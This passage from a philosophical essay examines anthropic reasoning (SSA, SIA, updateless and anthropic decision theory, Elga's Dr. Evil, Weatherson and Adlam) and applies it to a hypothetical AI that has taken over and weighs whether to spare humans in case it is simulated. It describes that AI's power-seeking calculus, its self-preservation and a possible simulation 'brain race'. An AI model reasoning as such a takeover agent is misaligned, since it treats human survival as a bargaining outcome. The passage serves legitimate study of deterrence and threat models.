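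Carlsmith accepts that this constrains what we can believe, but not that we have to conclude that we are simulated. Someone who learns that she can hardly be a real person in a world full of simulations can instead conclude that, if she is real, there are almost certainly no simulations. In Thomas's example, she could keep her credence in being simulated at about 10 per cent by lowering her credence that there are simulations, given that she is real, from 10 per cent to about 0.1 per cent. The drawback is that she would have to believe that, if we are real, something will almost certainly stop our descendants from running simulations, however easy it looks.

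Thomas's premise is closely related to the dispute between SSA and SIA. Suppose that, before considering her own existence, a person gives a world with simulations a 10 per cent chance, and that there are equally many real people with or without them. Under SIA, the chance of simulations is still 10 per cent given that she is real, and Thomas's ten to one follows. Under SSA with everybody in the reference class, being real is strong evidence against simulations, because only one person in 101 would be real if simulations existed. The chance falls to about 0.1 per cent, the same as in Carlsmith's alternative. So a follower of SSA can accept Thomas's proof and still think that she is probably real.

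The argument does not work in the two-world example, because a real takeover AI exists only in the failure world, where nobody runs simulations. If the AI is real, the expected ratio of simulated to real AIs is zero. But the AI might think that, even if it is real, somebody elsewhere in its universe may be simulating AIs like it. Even a 1 per cent chance of a thousand simulated AIs for each real one gives an expected ratio of 10.

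### When success happens somewhere else

SSA and SIA give the same answer when the reference class is the same size in every world, because SSA differs from SIA only in that it also divides by the size of that class. *Learning from the fact that you exist*, an earlier version of Carlsmith's discussion, gives an example in which God creates ten people however a coin lands. If it lands heads, one of them gets a red jacket and nine get blue ones, and if it lands tails, all ten get red ones. Someone who sees that her jacket is red should give heads a credence of 1/11 under either rule. Equal class sizes also explain why an AI that followed SSA with a class of all observers got about 0.5 when both worlds had equally many observers.

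The rules also agree if there is only one world to consider. Suppose the universe is big enough to contain a million civilisations like ours, and one in a thousand of them aligns its AI and later simulates a thousand takeovers. There are then 1,000,000 simulated takeover AIs and 999,000 real ones. An AI that knows this and follows SSA with the narrow class should reason as if it were randomly selected from all of them, which gives a credence of 0.50 that it is simulated. SIA gives the same answer. The values of p and N are the same as before, but success and failure are no longer alternative possibilities, because both happen.

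Much of the disagreement over the AI's credence therefore depends on whether the 0.001 is the chance that anyone succeeds at all or the share of civilisations that do. The AI may well be unsure which. Suppose it thinks that either one civilisation in 500 succeeds or none ever does, perhaps because the problem is too hard, and that the two are equally likely. Under SIA its credence is still 0.50. Under SSA with the narrow class, it is 0.33, because two thirds of takeover AIs are simulated in the first case and none are in the second.

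If each successful civilisation ran a million simulations instead of a thousand, the SIA answer would rise to 0.999, but the SSA answer would stay just below 0.50. With the narrow class, an AI that follows SSA can never give a higher probability to being simulated than it gave, before considering its own existence, to at least one civilisation succeeding.

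## Updateless and anthropic decision theory: choosing a policy without locating oneself

So far the takeover AI has estimated the probability that it is simulated, then decided what to do. Updateless decision theory (UDT) skips the first step. A UDT agent looks for the best policy, a rule that assigns an action to every observation it might make. It assumes that all its copies will follow whichever policy it picks. It evaluates each policy using the prior probabilities of the possible worlds, without updating them on its observations.

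Wei Dai proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). The first two problems in his later *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* are Sleeping Beauty and uncertainty about one's own location in general.

The standard illustration is a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A trustworthy and very reliable predictor, Omega, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have handed over the $100 after heads. Suppose the coin has landed heads. Paying will get you nothing in the world you are in. But in Dai's version, where the agent starts with $100, a policy of paying leaves it with nothing after heads and $10,100 after tails, an average of $5,050, while refusing leaves it with $100 either way. A follower of UDT therefore pays, even though it can see that the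 coin landed heads. *Updateless Decision Theory* explains that causal and evidential decision theorists refuse at this point, though both would have seen the value of agreeing if asked before the toss.

### Every copy at once

Dai treats an AI's decision as the output of a program whose input is everything the AI remembers and perceives. The same program may be running on the same input in several places, such as the original machine, a copy, and a simulation inside someone else's computer. It returns the same output in all of them, so the AI should work out what would happen across all these places for each possible output, and choose the output whose results it prefers. If it is unsure what the world is like, it does this for every candidate world and weights the results by each world's prior probability.

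There is no separate step in which the AI updates its beliefs. Some worlds don't affect the comparison because nothing in them depends on what the program does with this input, but the AI never sets their probabilities to zero. In ordinary cases, this gives the same answers as updating. One of Dai's examples is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and it scores points for accuracy. The policy that scores best on average is to state the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, as someone who updated after every draw would.

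*Another attempt to explain UDT* says that Sleeping Beauty can act as if it were both Monday and Tuesday until she learns what day it is. The essay summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once." Tomasik later adopted the same view in *Anthropics without Reference Classes*. Most of his essay looks for a better rule than random selection from a reference class. In 2015 he added an ending explaining that much of this reasoning was confused, and that ordinary prior probabilities are enough for someone who thinks of himself as the collection of all his copies.

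Choosing a whole policy matters because copies sometimes do best by acting differently. Suppose two copies, labelled 1 and 2, must each pick A or B without communicating, and each wins $10 if their picks differ. Neither can work out what to do by assuming that the other will make the same choice. The policy "1 takes A and 2 takes B" wins every time, as long as both copies settle on it rather than on "1 takes B and 2 takes A".

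Dai left two large problems open. One is how an agent should estimate the consequences of its program's output when it can't compute them all. The other is how to translate preferences about the physical world into preferences about programs. Neither affects the two-world example, where we fixed the consequences in advance.

### The policy calculation

Suppose the takeover AI has a non-indexical goal, one about the world as a whole, in which "I" and "here" play no part. It wants there to be more paperclips and does not care who makes them or where. Every takeover AI in either world has the same evidence, so the only policies to compare are sparing the humans and not sparing them:

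| Policy | Success world (p = 0.001) | Failure world (1 − p = 0.999) | Expected result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spare | 1,000 AIs gain 10 planets each | 1 AI loses 1 planet | pNR − (1 − p)c = 10 − 0.999 = about +9 planets |
| Don't spare | no change | no change | 0 |

The AI spares the humans without ever revising the 0.001 or asking how likely it is to be simulated.

With these rewards and losses, a hundred simulations would be just enough, because the expected gain would be 1 planet and the expected loss 0.999. A causal decision theorist who used SIA needed the same number. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) prove in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* that this kind of agreement holds quite generally, though not always.

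The two AIs would describe what they are doing very differently. With a million simulations, the follower of SIA is 99.9 per cent sure that humans succeeded. The updateless AI can go on treating their success as a thousand-to-one long shot. It spares the humans because its policy would pay off a million times over if they had succeeded. (This assumes that each AI's reward stays at ten planets however many simulations there are, which would be false if the successful humans had only a fixed number of planets to give away.)

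### Why Armstrong gives up on the probability

Armstrong's anthropic decision theory (ADT) is a version of the updateless approach for problems with copies. He arrives at it by asking whether anything could settle what Sleeping Beauty should believe, and he concludes that the usual arguments for one probability over another all fail in her case.

Long-run frequencies are the simplest of these. If the experimenters repeat Beauty's experiment a thousand times, they will get about 500 heads, with one awakening each, and 500 tails, with two each. If she guesses tails every time she wakes, she is right on 1,000 of 1,500 awakenings but in only 500 of 1,000 experiments. The first count supports the thirder, and the second supports the halfer. The takeover AI has the same problem on a larger scale. Out of a million histories distributed according to the prior, 1,000 contain a thousand simulated takeover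 AIs each, and 999,000 contain one real one. An AI that guesses "I am simulated" will be right about half the time if we count AIs, but in only one history in a thousand.

Armstrong thinks the ambiguity remains even if probability measures a state of belief and not a frequency, because we still have to say what makes such beliefs accurate. Someone who gives a probability of 1/2 to each of many events expects to be wrong half the time. Beauty has to know whether this means half the times she makes an estimate or half the experiments. She becomes a halfer if she first weighs up the possible worlds and then asks who she is in each, and a thirder if she does it in the other order. Armstrong also distrusts our intuitions about who we should expect to be. Evolution gave us a sense of identity that helps us plan for the future, but our ancestors never had to deal with duplication or amnesia potions.

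The remaining argument uses Dutch books, sets of bets that are certain to lose money overall. An agent can avoid them only if its degrees of belief behave like probabilities and change in the standard way, but this doesn't settle which probabilities it should start from. Some philosophers have tried to extend the argument to Beauty to support betting odds like those of SIA. Armstrong replies that this depends on an assumption about how much Beauty on Monday cares about money that Beauty on Tuesday wins. If she doesn't care at all, a combination of bets that loses money across both days need not be a loss to anyone.

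Armstrong calls the failure of the Dutch books one of the strongest reasons to think that probability is the wrong tool here. He is right that none of these arguments establishes a single probability, but there are other arguments, such as Dorr's argument from the bell, which relies on two situations being alike in every way that matters rather than on bets or frequencies. A thirder who finds it convincing can accept everything Armstrong says about betting and still think Beauty should be 1/3 confident of heads.

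### Three principles instead of a credence

Armstrong wants to show that Beauty can decide well without settling this dispute. Each time she wakes, someone offers her a coupon that will pay £1 if the coin landed tails. She has to decide the most she would pay for it.

Take a Beauty with a non-indexical goal, who puts all her winnings towards it. On Sunday she can see that, at a price of £x, her later selves will buy one worthless coupon after heads and two winning coupons after tails. The expected profit for the cause is

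½ × 2(1 − x) − ½ × x = 1 − 3x/2,

which is positive for any price below 2/3 of a pound. She would like her later selves to buy at those prices and refuse at higher ones.

Armstrong's first principle, which he calls anthropic diachronic consistency, lets Beauty bring this about. It holds that an agent can commit itself to a future decision unless its later self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. Beauty might do this by leaving money with a third party, making a public promise or rewiring her own motives. On Sunday she can commit all her later selves, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, because the amnesia potion will make her forget the commitment.

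In the Incubator thought experiment, a machine creates people after the coin toss, so they have no equivalent of Beauty's Sunday. To cover them, Armstrong adds a principle he calls irrelevant outside details. If two problems have identical agents facing identical choices, with the same consequences and probabilities, the agents should decide alike in both, whatever events led up to the choice. He imagines a Beauty who has forgotten everything before Monday and is offered the chance to buy those memories back for just long enough to make her decision. It seems that she shouldn't pay, because nothing she could remember would help. If so, newly created people should buy the coupon at the same prices as a Beauty who remembers Sunday.

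Nobody existed beforehand who could have committed the AIs in both worlds to a policy, so the takeover AI has to rely on this principle and act as if somebody had.

A third principle, "irrelevant inside details", covers selfish agents, whose preferences differ from those of their copies. It says that if two situations allow the same combinations of decisions, and each combination gives every agent the same utility in both, the agents should decide the same way in both. Identical copies always choose alike, so we need to consider only the combinations in which they all buy or all refuse. A causal decision theorist can object that this assumes evidential reasoning, because Beauty's choice on Monday doesn't cause her choice on Tuesday. Armstrong answers that the principle can be seen as a deal that selfish agents would want everyone to adopt, because they would all do better if everyone followed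 it. This reply will appeal more to someone who can still make deals than to a causal decision theorist who already has a coupon.

### The answer depends on what the AI values

Beauty's price of 2/3 is what we would expect from a thirder, but it comes from her values rather than any view about the coin, so it changes if her values change.

Nothing changes if Beauty is an altruist who adds up the wellbeing of all her copies, since a win after tails still counts twice. The result is different if she cares about their average wellbeing. After tails, two copies each make a profit of 1 − x, so the average is also 1 − x. The expected value is ½(1 − x) − ½x = ½ − x, so she will pay at most 1/2, as a halfer would.

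The difference is much greater for the takeover AI. If it cares about the average outcome of its copies, a thousand rewards of ten planets count as ten planets. The expected gain from sparing the humans is pR = 0.01 planets and the expected loss is still 0.999, so it does not spare them. Running more simulations would not change its decision, and the humans of the success world would have to offer each AI about a thousand planets instead of ten.

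It also matters who else is included in the average. Armstrong shows that if Beauty averages over a huge population that includes many people besides her copies, her price rises to almost 2/3. He compares this to the way Beauty's credence under SSA depends on her reference class. Likewise, if the AI averages over all observers, and both worlds contain the same large number of them, the averages are just the totals divided by that number, and the AI spares the humans. But if the success world contains 10^16 observers and the failure world only 10^11, as in the earlier example, the gains are divided among so many observers that the expected loss is about ten thousand times the expected gain.

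Armstrong then distinguishes two kinds of agents who care only about themselves. In Incubator, the machine creates one person after heads and two after tails. The two possible people, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White, are identical apart from their names, and after heads the machine is equally likely to create either.

A physically selfish Beauty cares only about the person who is physically her. If the coin lands heads and the machine creates Snow White, Beauty doesn't exist and loses nothing. She therefore loses £x with probability 1/4 and gains £(1 − x) with probability 1/2, so the coupon is worth buying below £2/3. A psychologically selfish Beauty thinks that a lone person with exactly her mind is her, even if that person is called Snow White. She therefore loses £x with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4, which lowers the threshold to £1/2.

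To apply this to the AI, suppose that any of the thousand AIs of the success world might have been the single AI of the failure world. A physically selfish AI then counts the loss of a planet only in the one case in a thousand in which it would be the AI that loses it:

| What the AI cares about | Expected gain from sparing | Expected loss | Spares? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total paperclips, or its copies' planets added together | pNR = 10 | (1 − p)c = 0.999 | Yes |
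| The average over its copies | pR = 0.01 | (1 − p)c = 0.999 | No |
| Itself, in the psychological sense | pR = 0.01 | (1 − p)c = 0.999 | No |
| Itself, in the physical sense | pR = 0.01 | (1 − p)c/N = 0.000999 | Yes |

Whether an AI that wants planets for itself spares us may therefore depend on what it counts as "itself". People who hope for deterrence should prefer an AI that wants to maximize paperclips to one that wants planets for itself and counts any perfect copy as itself.

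The result is less fragile if the AI mainly wants to survive. Suppose the simulators shut down every AI that harms its humans and let the others run as long as they like. In the failure world, leaving the humans alive gives them a small chance of destroying the AI, say 0.0001. Even if the AI cares only about the average of its copies, sparing the humans raises its chance of survival by p × 1 = 0.001 and lowers it by 0.999 × 0.0001, or about 0.0001. The gain is about ten times the loss, so the AI spares them. The figures are the same for an AI that is selfish in the psychological sense.

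The number of simulations does not affect this calculation. The result depends on the AI risking very little to win nearly everything it wants. An AI that cares about the average spares the humans whenever c/R, the ratio of what it could lose to what it could gain, is below p/(1 − p), which is about one in a thousand here. The ratio is one in ten for planets and one in ten thousand for survival, so only survival meets the condition. The survival case assumes that the AI would be as happy to live on the simulators' terms as to be in charge of a real universe.

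### Can an updateless agent be selfish?

Armstrong at first didn't distinguish two kinds of selfishness, and thought that selfish agents would behave like those who care about the average. *Anthropic decision theory for selfish agents* challenged this view with a thought experiment about gnomes, and the resulting discussion produced the argument for a price of 2/3. He now thinks that both kinds of selfishness are consistent, and that ordinary life never forced us to choose between them because nobody had copies. He also thinks that selfishness isn't a stable concept, since an agent that can change its definition of "self" will often have a reason to do so.

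Dai generalizes the problem in *Where do selfish values come from?* He describes three ways to build a selfish agent. The first agent cares about what it perceives, such as its own pleasure. The second has a fixed goal that contains a detailed description of one individual, who happens to be the agent. The third starts out caring about everyone and stops caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observations.

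The first and third kinds of agent would want to change themselves. Suppose an agent of the first kind is about to be copied, and one of the two copies will then have to choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other. Beforehand, the agent would prefer the chooser to be generous, because it might end up as either copy. Afterwards, the chooser will take the single unit for itself. The original agent therefore has a reason to make itself less selfish before it is copied. Dai notes that both kinds of agent also refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging.

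Only the second design is stable, and it doesn't fit humans, who are not born with detailed descriptions of themselves in their brains. An AI could write such a description, but a takeover AI couldn't use it to favour itself over its copies, because all thousand simulated AIs would fit any description it could check. To single out one of them, the description would have to include something the AI doesn't know, such as which computer it is running on. So an updateless takeover AI can care about all AIs that fit the description, and must then decide whether to add or average their gains. Dai drew no firm conclusion, except that selfishness may involve as many philosophical difficulties as altruism.

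### AIs that are not identical

Real takeover AIs would differ from one another, but Armstrong's three principles apply only to identical agents. He extends the theory with self-confirming linkings. A linking is any restriction on the combinations of decisions that two agents could make, for example that both will decide the same way. It is self-confirming if it comes true whenever both agents believe it.

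Two identical prisoners who believe that they will make the same choice both cooperate, so their belief is correct. If they believed instead that they would make opposite choices, they would reason alike from that belief and make the same choice, so the belief would be false. An agent that follows ADT looks for self-confirming linkings, such as the first belief, and accepts them with any agent that would do the same. It then maximises expected utility given those linkings, using the ordinary prior probabilities of the worlds. Armstrong observes that causal decision theorists also have a self-confirming linking, the assumption that everyone decides independently. This assumption often leaves all of them worse off than the alternatives would.

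In his example, two Beauties with the same goal are each 50 per cent likely to value the coupon at 5 pence more than it pays, perhaps because they like its colour. If the price is below 2/3 of a pound, both will buy, and if it is more than 5 pence above that, both will refuse. At those prices they can safely believe that they will make the same decision. In between, the belief would undermine itself, because a Beauty who liked the colour would buy and one who did not would refuse.

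The same test works for the takeover AIs. Suppose that half of them would lose one planet by sparing Earth, and the other half would lose one and a half because their industry would be delayed longer. With a thousand simulations, the expected gain if all of them spare the humans is 10 planets, far more than either kind expects to lose. If they believe that they will all decide alike, they will all spare the humans. With only 120 simulations, the expected gain is 1.2 planets. The first kind expects to lose about 1 planet and would still spare the humans, but the second expects to lose about 1.5 and would not, so the belief that they all decide alike would be false.

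AIs with different goals can still have reason to spare. If half the simulated AIs want paperclips and half want staples, the paperclip AIs can expect only 5 planets from the success world. But if the AI of the failure world is also equally likely to have either goal, their expected loss halves too, so the expected gain from sparing is still ten times the expected loss. The paperclip AIs don't need the staple AIs to cooperate. An AI whose goal the simulators would never give to a simulated AI has no reason to join in, because none of the planets would go to anything it wants.

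Armstrong's theory is incomplete when agents differ in what they stand to gain, because they may then disagree about which linking to adopt and have to negotiate. He assumes they have an agreed method of dividing the gains but doesn't specify it. He therefore presents ADT as a practical way of securing certain benefits, without claiming that it is the ideal decision theory.

### What should the AI believe?

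The main objection to this approach is that a theory of action doesn't answer a question about belief. A person might be curious whether she is in a simulation, or whether humanity will soon die out, even if she has nothing to decide.

Armstrong's reply is that the paradoxes which made the question seem urgent disappear once somebody has to act. If the Presumptuous Philosopher is an altruist who adds up everyone's winnings, Armstrong thinks that she is right to bet on the larger universe at enormous odds. Vast numbers of philosophers just like her will win the same bet if the universe is large, and very few will lose it if the universe is small. If she is selfish, she bets at even odds and there is nothing presumptuous about her. (This has to be selfishness of the psychological kind, since a physically selfish philosopher would bet like the altruist.)

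Armstrong treats the Doomsday argument in the same way. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, and a thousand times as many people will ever live if it does. You can have a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives, or one that pays £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. Someone who cares about average wellbeing will value the second coupon about 500 times as much, because £1 hardly changes the average if humanity survives and so many more people live. She may give extinction the same probability as everyone else, even though her choice looks like a fear of extinction.

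ADT also handles some infinite cases in which SIA gives no answer. If the expected number of simulations is infinite, a paperclip maximiser can still compare an infinite expected gain from sparing the humans with a loss of less than one planet. Armstrong claims more broadly that ADT works as usual if utilities are bounded or the agent has finitely many options. But having finitely many options doesn't always seem to be enough. If other simulators would reward the AI infinitely often for killing the humans, both policies would have infinite expected gains, and an AI with an unbounded goal could not rank them.

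*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (2024) rejects the idea that beliefs must be justified by the good decisions they lead to. It suggests that even someone whose whole life consisted of a single choice would have reason to form beliefs about her situation first. It also calls it bizarre to fit one's beliefs to one's values. An AI that inferred its credence from its behaviour would be about half sure that it was simulated if it cared about the total, and almost certain that it was real if it cared about the average. Armstrong would agree that this is absurd, but he doesn't regard the betting odds as beliefs. He points out that one can restate ADT using several different probability assignments, and concludes from this that none of them is fundamental.

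The essay also disputes the common argument that Beauty must ignore her own existence as evidence because she would otherwise accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose she is offered a bet on Sunday that wins about $15 on heads and loses about $15 on tails, and another at each awakening that loses about $20 on heads and wins about $5 on tails. If the amounts are slightly in her favour, a Beauty who combines SIA with evidential decision theory will accept every bet and lose about $5 however the coin lands. The essay replies that she would foresee this on Sunday and, if she could, commit to taking only the first bet, and that if she couldn't commit, she would wake up thinking tails likely, and the second bet would be a good one given that belief.

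This reply matters for the takeover AI, which had no equivalent of Sleeping Beauty's Sunday, when it could have committed to a policy in advance. The essay compares two agents who meet Omega's counterfactual mugging. It argues that an agent who had the opportunity to commit in advance should pay. The other agent has been in the problem since it began to exist, and should keep its money because the world in which the coin landed the other way doesn't exist. Armstrong's principle about outside details requires both agents to act alike, but the essay argues that there is no reason to accept a requirement of that kind unless one already finds it compelling.

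The AI in the running example doesn't have to take sides in this dispute yet. The agent in counterfactual mugging has seen the coin land heads, and it pays for the sake of a world it knows isn't real. The takeover AI has seen nothing that rules out either the success world or the failure world. If it takes responsibility for its copies' choices as well as its own, it can add up what its policy would achieve in both worlds without giving weight to one it knows is unreal. It would have to take sides only if it found proof that its world was real, and then had to decide whether to keep sparing the humans for the sake of simulated AIs it knew had never existed.

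## The case against any probability of being simulated

Armstrong gave up on self-locating probabilities because he could find no way to settle them. Other philosophers argue that these probabilities have no correct values, because reason does not determine how confident you should be that you are one particular member of a group of identical observers. They dispute Bostrom's step from "most observers like me are simulated" to "I am probably simulated". The best-known defence of a similar step uses a thought experiment in which a villain is deterred by the creation of a copy of him.

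### Dr. Evil and his duplicate

In *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief* (2004), the philosopher Adam Elga imagines Dr. Evil in an impregnable battlestation on the moon, about to destroy the Earth. Dr. Evil receives a letter from the Philosophy Defense Force, which never lies. The Force has made a duplicate of him, who is in a replica of the battlestation reading the same letter. If the duplicate surrenders within ten minutes, the Force will treat him well, and otherwise it will torture him. Elga asks whether Dr. Evil, who doesn't care what happens to duplicates, should surrender.

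Elga thinks Dr. Evil should surrender, because after reading the letter he ought to be exactly as confident that he is the duplicate as that he is the original, and his plans aren't worth the risk of torture. Nelson's rogue AI is in much the same position, except that Dr. Evil knows for certain that the duplicate exists.

Elga argues for the even split with a simpler case. Researchers duplicate a man called Al in his sleep, and also toss a coin that has a 10 per cent chance of landing heads and no effect on the duplication. When Al wakes, he doesn't know how the coin landed or whether he is Al or the duplicate. Elga makes three claims about his credence in heads:

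1. It should be 10 per cent.
2. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that he is Al.
3. It should still be 10 per cent if he learns that either he is Al and the coin landed heads, or he is the duplicate and the coin landed tails.

By the second claim, "tails, and I am Al" is nine times as probable as "heads, and I am Al". By the third, so is "tails, and I am the duplicate". The two tails possibilities are therefore equally probable, and the first claim settles the rest:

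| | I am Al | I am the duplicate |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | 5% | 5% |
| Tails | 45% | 45% |

The third claim is the controversial one. Elga defends it with a variant in which only one man wakes, Al after heads or the duplicate after tails, while the other stays in a coma. Whoever wakes knows what the third claim supposes. Elga thinks that the man has learned nothing about the coin overnight and should keep his credence in heads at 10 per cent. If he instead concluded from his memories of Al's childhood that he is Al and that the coin landed heads, whoever woke would be confident of heads, although the coin lands tails nine times in ten.

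Elga is not entirely comfortable with his conclusion about Dr. Evil. Dr. Evil could have protected himself by stocking the battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, all with his experiences and all due to be tortured if they surrender. He would then think he was probably one of those brains, and fight on. The Force could respond with thousands of brains of its own, and Dr. Evil with millions. Elga dislikes the idea that Earth's fate might depend on such a "brain race". An AI that had seized power and had a planet's worth of computers could also enter such a race.

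### Ignorance is not an even chance

Brian Weatherson accepts that Dr. Evil has no more reason to think he is the original than the duplicate, but denies that this makes the odds even. His argument in *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005) relies on an old distinction in economics between risk and uncertainty. A roulette player faces risk, because she has good reason to give each slot the same probability. Whether there will be a nuclear attack on an American city this century is uncertain, because nobody has grounds to give it a precise probability. Weatherson thinks Elga treats an uncertain question as a risky one, and so bases action on ignorance alone.

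He would represent Dr. Evil's state of mind by a range of probabilities, which might run from 0.2 to 0.8 both for being the original and for being the duplicate. This treats the two possibilities alike without assigning either a probability of 1/2.

Weatherson rejects the coma argument with a story about a horse race. Mack picks one of six horses by rolling a fair die. Jane knows this but knows nothing about horses. For her, the die is a matter of risk, with a one in six chance that it landed on 2, but the race is a matter of uncertainty, and she has no precise probability that horse 2 won. Then she hears Mack celebrating his win next door, and realises that the die landed on 2 only if horse 2 won. Weatherson thinks her opinion about the die should now become as vague as her opinion about the horse. Similarly, the man who wakes while the other stays in a coma knows that the coin landed heads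 only if he is Al. He has no reason to raise or lower his credence in heads, but Weatherson denies that this gives him a reason to keep it at exactly 10 per cent.

He also argues that indifference causes problems when the number of copies has no limit. In one case, Dr. Evil tells Odysseus that he will roll a fair die and torture him on a six. On any other number he will release Odysseus, make two duplicates of him as he was when he came in, tell them the same story and roll again for both, and so on. Each Odysseus seems to have a one-in-six chance of being tortured. But if there turns out to be one Odysseus in all, he is tortured; if there are three, two are; and if there are seven, four are. More than half are tortured whatever the total, so indifference seems to put the chance above 1/2. A follower of Elga can avoid this conclusion only by denying that something more than 50 per cent likely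 given each possible total must be more than 50 per cent likely overall, and Weatherson would rather give up indifference than deny that.

Deterrence can still work if the AI's probability of being simulated is vague. Suppose there is one real takeover AI and one simulated copy, with the usual stakes of ten planets to gain and one to lose. If the AI's credence that it is the copy ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, it expects to gain between 1.2 and 7.8 planets by sparing its humans, so sparing them is better across the whole range. The better choice is unclear only if the range extends below the 9 per cent threshold. Weatherson allows that the range might run from 0 to 1.

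### What a human knows and a simulation doesn't

Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) had already attacked Bostrom's use of indifference. Its simplest objection is that, on some theories, your evidence includes more than your experiences. It might include the fact that something is stimulating your eyes, and a simulated person has no eyes. A human would then have evidence that she is human, even though a simulated person would feel just as sure.

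This would be bad news for deterrence. A real takeover AI that watches the world through cameras would have evidence that it has cameras, and it is the one whose mind the scheme is meant to change. (An AI that was unsure about this theory of evidence would still have some doubt.)

Weatherson's other main objection is that the indifference principle gives contradictory results if it is also applied to an invented category. Someone once stubbed her toe while drinking vodka, watching baseball and thinking about the simulation argument, and she is confident that nobody else has had quite that experience. A "suman" is either a human who has had the experience or a simulated person who hasn't. If over 90 per cent of people are simulated, nearly as many are sumans. By the indifference principle, she should then conclude that she is probably simulated and also that she is probably a suman. But she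 knows she had the experience, so she can't be both. Bostrom therefore needs a version of the principle that applies to "simulated" but not to "suman", and Weatherson argues that no purely formal restriction will provide one.

Bostrom (2005), in *The simulation argument*, replied to both objections and distinguished his argument from the traditional worry that one might be a brain in a vat. A traditional sceptic needn't offer any reason to think that such brains exist. The simulation argument applies to people who already believe, on ordinary evidence, that most minds like theirs are simulated, which makes it harder for them to dismiss the possibility that they are simulated too.

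The "suman" objection looks like the weaker one. Every theory of learning from experience has to treat some properties as more natural than others, or we could not infer from green emeralds that the next one will be green. Weatherson anticipates this answer and replies that natural hypotheses are exactly the ones evidence ought to affect, so it would be odd if none of a person's evidence bore on whether she is human. He concludes only that it is permissible to be confident you are human, even if you know that most people like you are simulated.

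*Indifference and Bias in Self-Locating Probability* (Dogramaci, Goldstein and colleagues, 2026) examines a bolder view, that reason requires a bias against being a deceived observer. On this view there is a right probability, but it is lower than counting all observers equally would give. In the version of the running example where both worlds have equally many observers and the AI includes them all in its reference class, its credence that it is simulated was about 0.5. If each simulated AI counts for a tenth as much as an undeceived observer, that credence falls to about 0.09, almost exactly the threshold for sparing.

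The bias leads to odd probabilities for coin tosses. Suppose an undeceived person lives on Monday, and a fair coin toss then determines whether the only person living on Tuesday will be deceived (heads) or undeceived (tails). If the person on Monday should give heads and tails even odds, a tenfold bias towards being undeceived implies that someone who didn't yet know which day it was, or anything else about her situation, should give heads a probability of about 35 per cent.

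### Credences that record what one cares about

In *Against Self-Location* (2024), Emily Adlam, a philosopher at Chapman University, separates two kinds of uncertainty. If you wake without an alarm and wonder what time it is, you can base your credences on what you know about the biological process that determined when you woke. But if you are one of several identical copies, no process put you in one body rather than another, and once you know everything about all the copies, there is no further physical fact to discover. Adlam calls this second kind pure self-locating uncertainty, and argues that reason doesn't require you to be indifferent between the copies or biased toward any of them, so any credences that obey the laws of probability are rational.

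The usual practical argument for indifference is that people who follow it win more bets, as Bostrom's ninety prisoners in blue cells do. Adlam asks why one prisoner should care how many of the others win. In a variation on an idea from the philosopher David Albert, scientists make five copies of a woman, assign them the numbers 1, 1, 2, 4 and 10 at random, and feed them in proportion to their numbers during a year-long coma. When the copies wake, each must bet on her own number, and because they are identical, they all make the same bet. If they want as many winners as possible, they should bet on 1. If they care about each copy in proportion to her body mass, and the copy with the 10 is heavy enough, they should bet on 10.

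Adlam's general result is that if a copy's winnings have weight c_i in your goal, you should bet as if your credence in being that copy were

p_i = c_i / (the sum of all the weights).

In pure self-location, your goal already fixes the "probabilities" and no experiment could correct them, so Adlam concludes that they are a record of how much you care about each copy. An ordinary coin is different, because knowing that you want to win money doesn't tell you how often it lands heads.

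Adlam also rejects the idea that indifference is a basic principle of rational belief. She appeals to Bertrand's paradox, in which indifference gives different answers depending on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide the results of a die roll into "one" and "not one", indifference gives a one a probability of 1/2. We can tell that this is wrong because we can study how people throw dice and check our predictions against the results. We can also divide identical copies by head or by body mass, but no process decides which copy you are, so Adlam thinks nothing can show that one division is right. She rejects Elga's coma argument for the same reason. When only one man wakes, the remaining possibilities belong to different worlds, and an ordinary coin toss decides between them. Adlam sees no reason to apply the credences that suit that case to one in which both men are awake.

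Someone who knows that exactly one of a thousand identical people is simulated seems obliged to think that they probably aren't the one, but Adlam's view allows them to be sure that they are. A natural objection is that this person could be certain of not being simulated if none of the thousand were, and a single exception should hardly matter. Adlam answers that the certainty in that case may come from knowing that no simulated person could have such experiences, which even one exception would refute. This explains how the two cases could differ, but it won't persuade many people that they may believe whatever they like when one of the thousand is simulated.

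Adlam applies this to the simulation argument in *Questioning Self-Location*, a summary of her case. She says that even if simulated minds far outnumber real ones, we can simply choose to give more credence to being real.

A takeover AI's decision would then depend on its goals in the way it seemed to depend on its credence that it is simulated. Take the universe described earlier, where a million civilisations produce 1,000,000 simulated takeover AIs and 999,000 real ones. With the usual stakes, an AI that acts on Adlam's weights will spare its humans as long as it cares about a simulated AI's planets at least a tenth as much as a real one's. A paperclip maximiser easily meets this condition, because its goal doesn't depend on which AI wins a planet. An AI that cares only about copies of itself in base reality doesn't meet it, however many simulations there are. Armstrong's theory also makes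 the decision depend on values, but Armstrong doesn't call the weights credences.

### No rational choice for a selfish AI

In *Anthropic Reasoning and Perspective-Based Arguments* (2020) and the discussion below it, the pseudonymous writer dadadarren denies that such credences make sense. On this view, you can reason from your own perspective, where it is simply given which person is "I", or from a god's-eye view, where no person is special, but you can't mix the two in one argument. The simulation argument does mix them, because it needs the god's-eye view to treat all observers alike and the first-person view to pick out one of them as "I".

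dadadarren argues that we can sensibly ask how likely a randomly chosen observer is to be simulated, but that the question of how likely *I* am to be simulated has no answer, even if the truth is written on the back of a piece of paper in front of me. One commenter objected that people can refuse to make predictions about anything, and that the existence of copies is no special reason to refuse here. If I can put a probability on which label someone gave me at random, the commenter argued, I should be able to put one on what the paper says. dadadarren replied that the label comes from an experiment, which can be described from a single perspective, but no experiment decided which person is "I".

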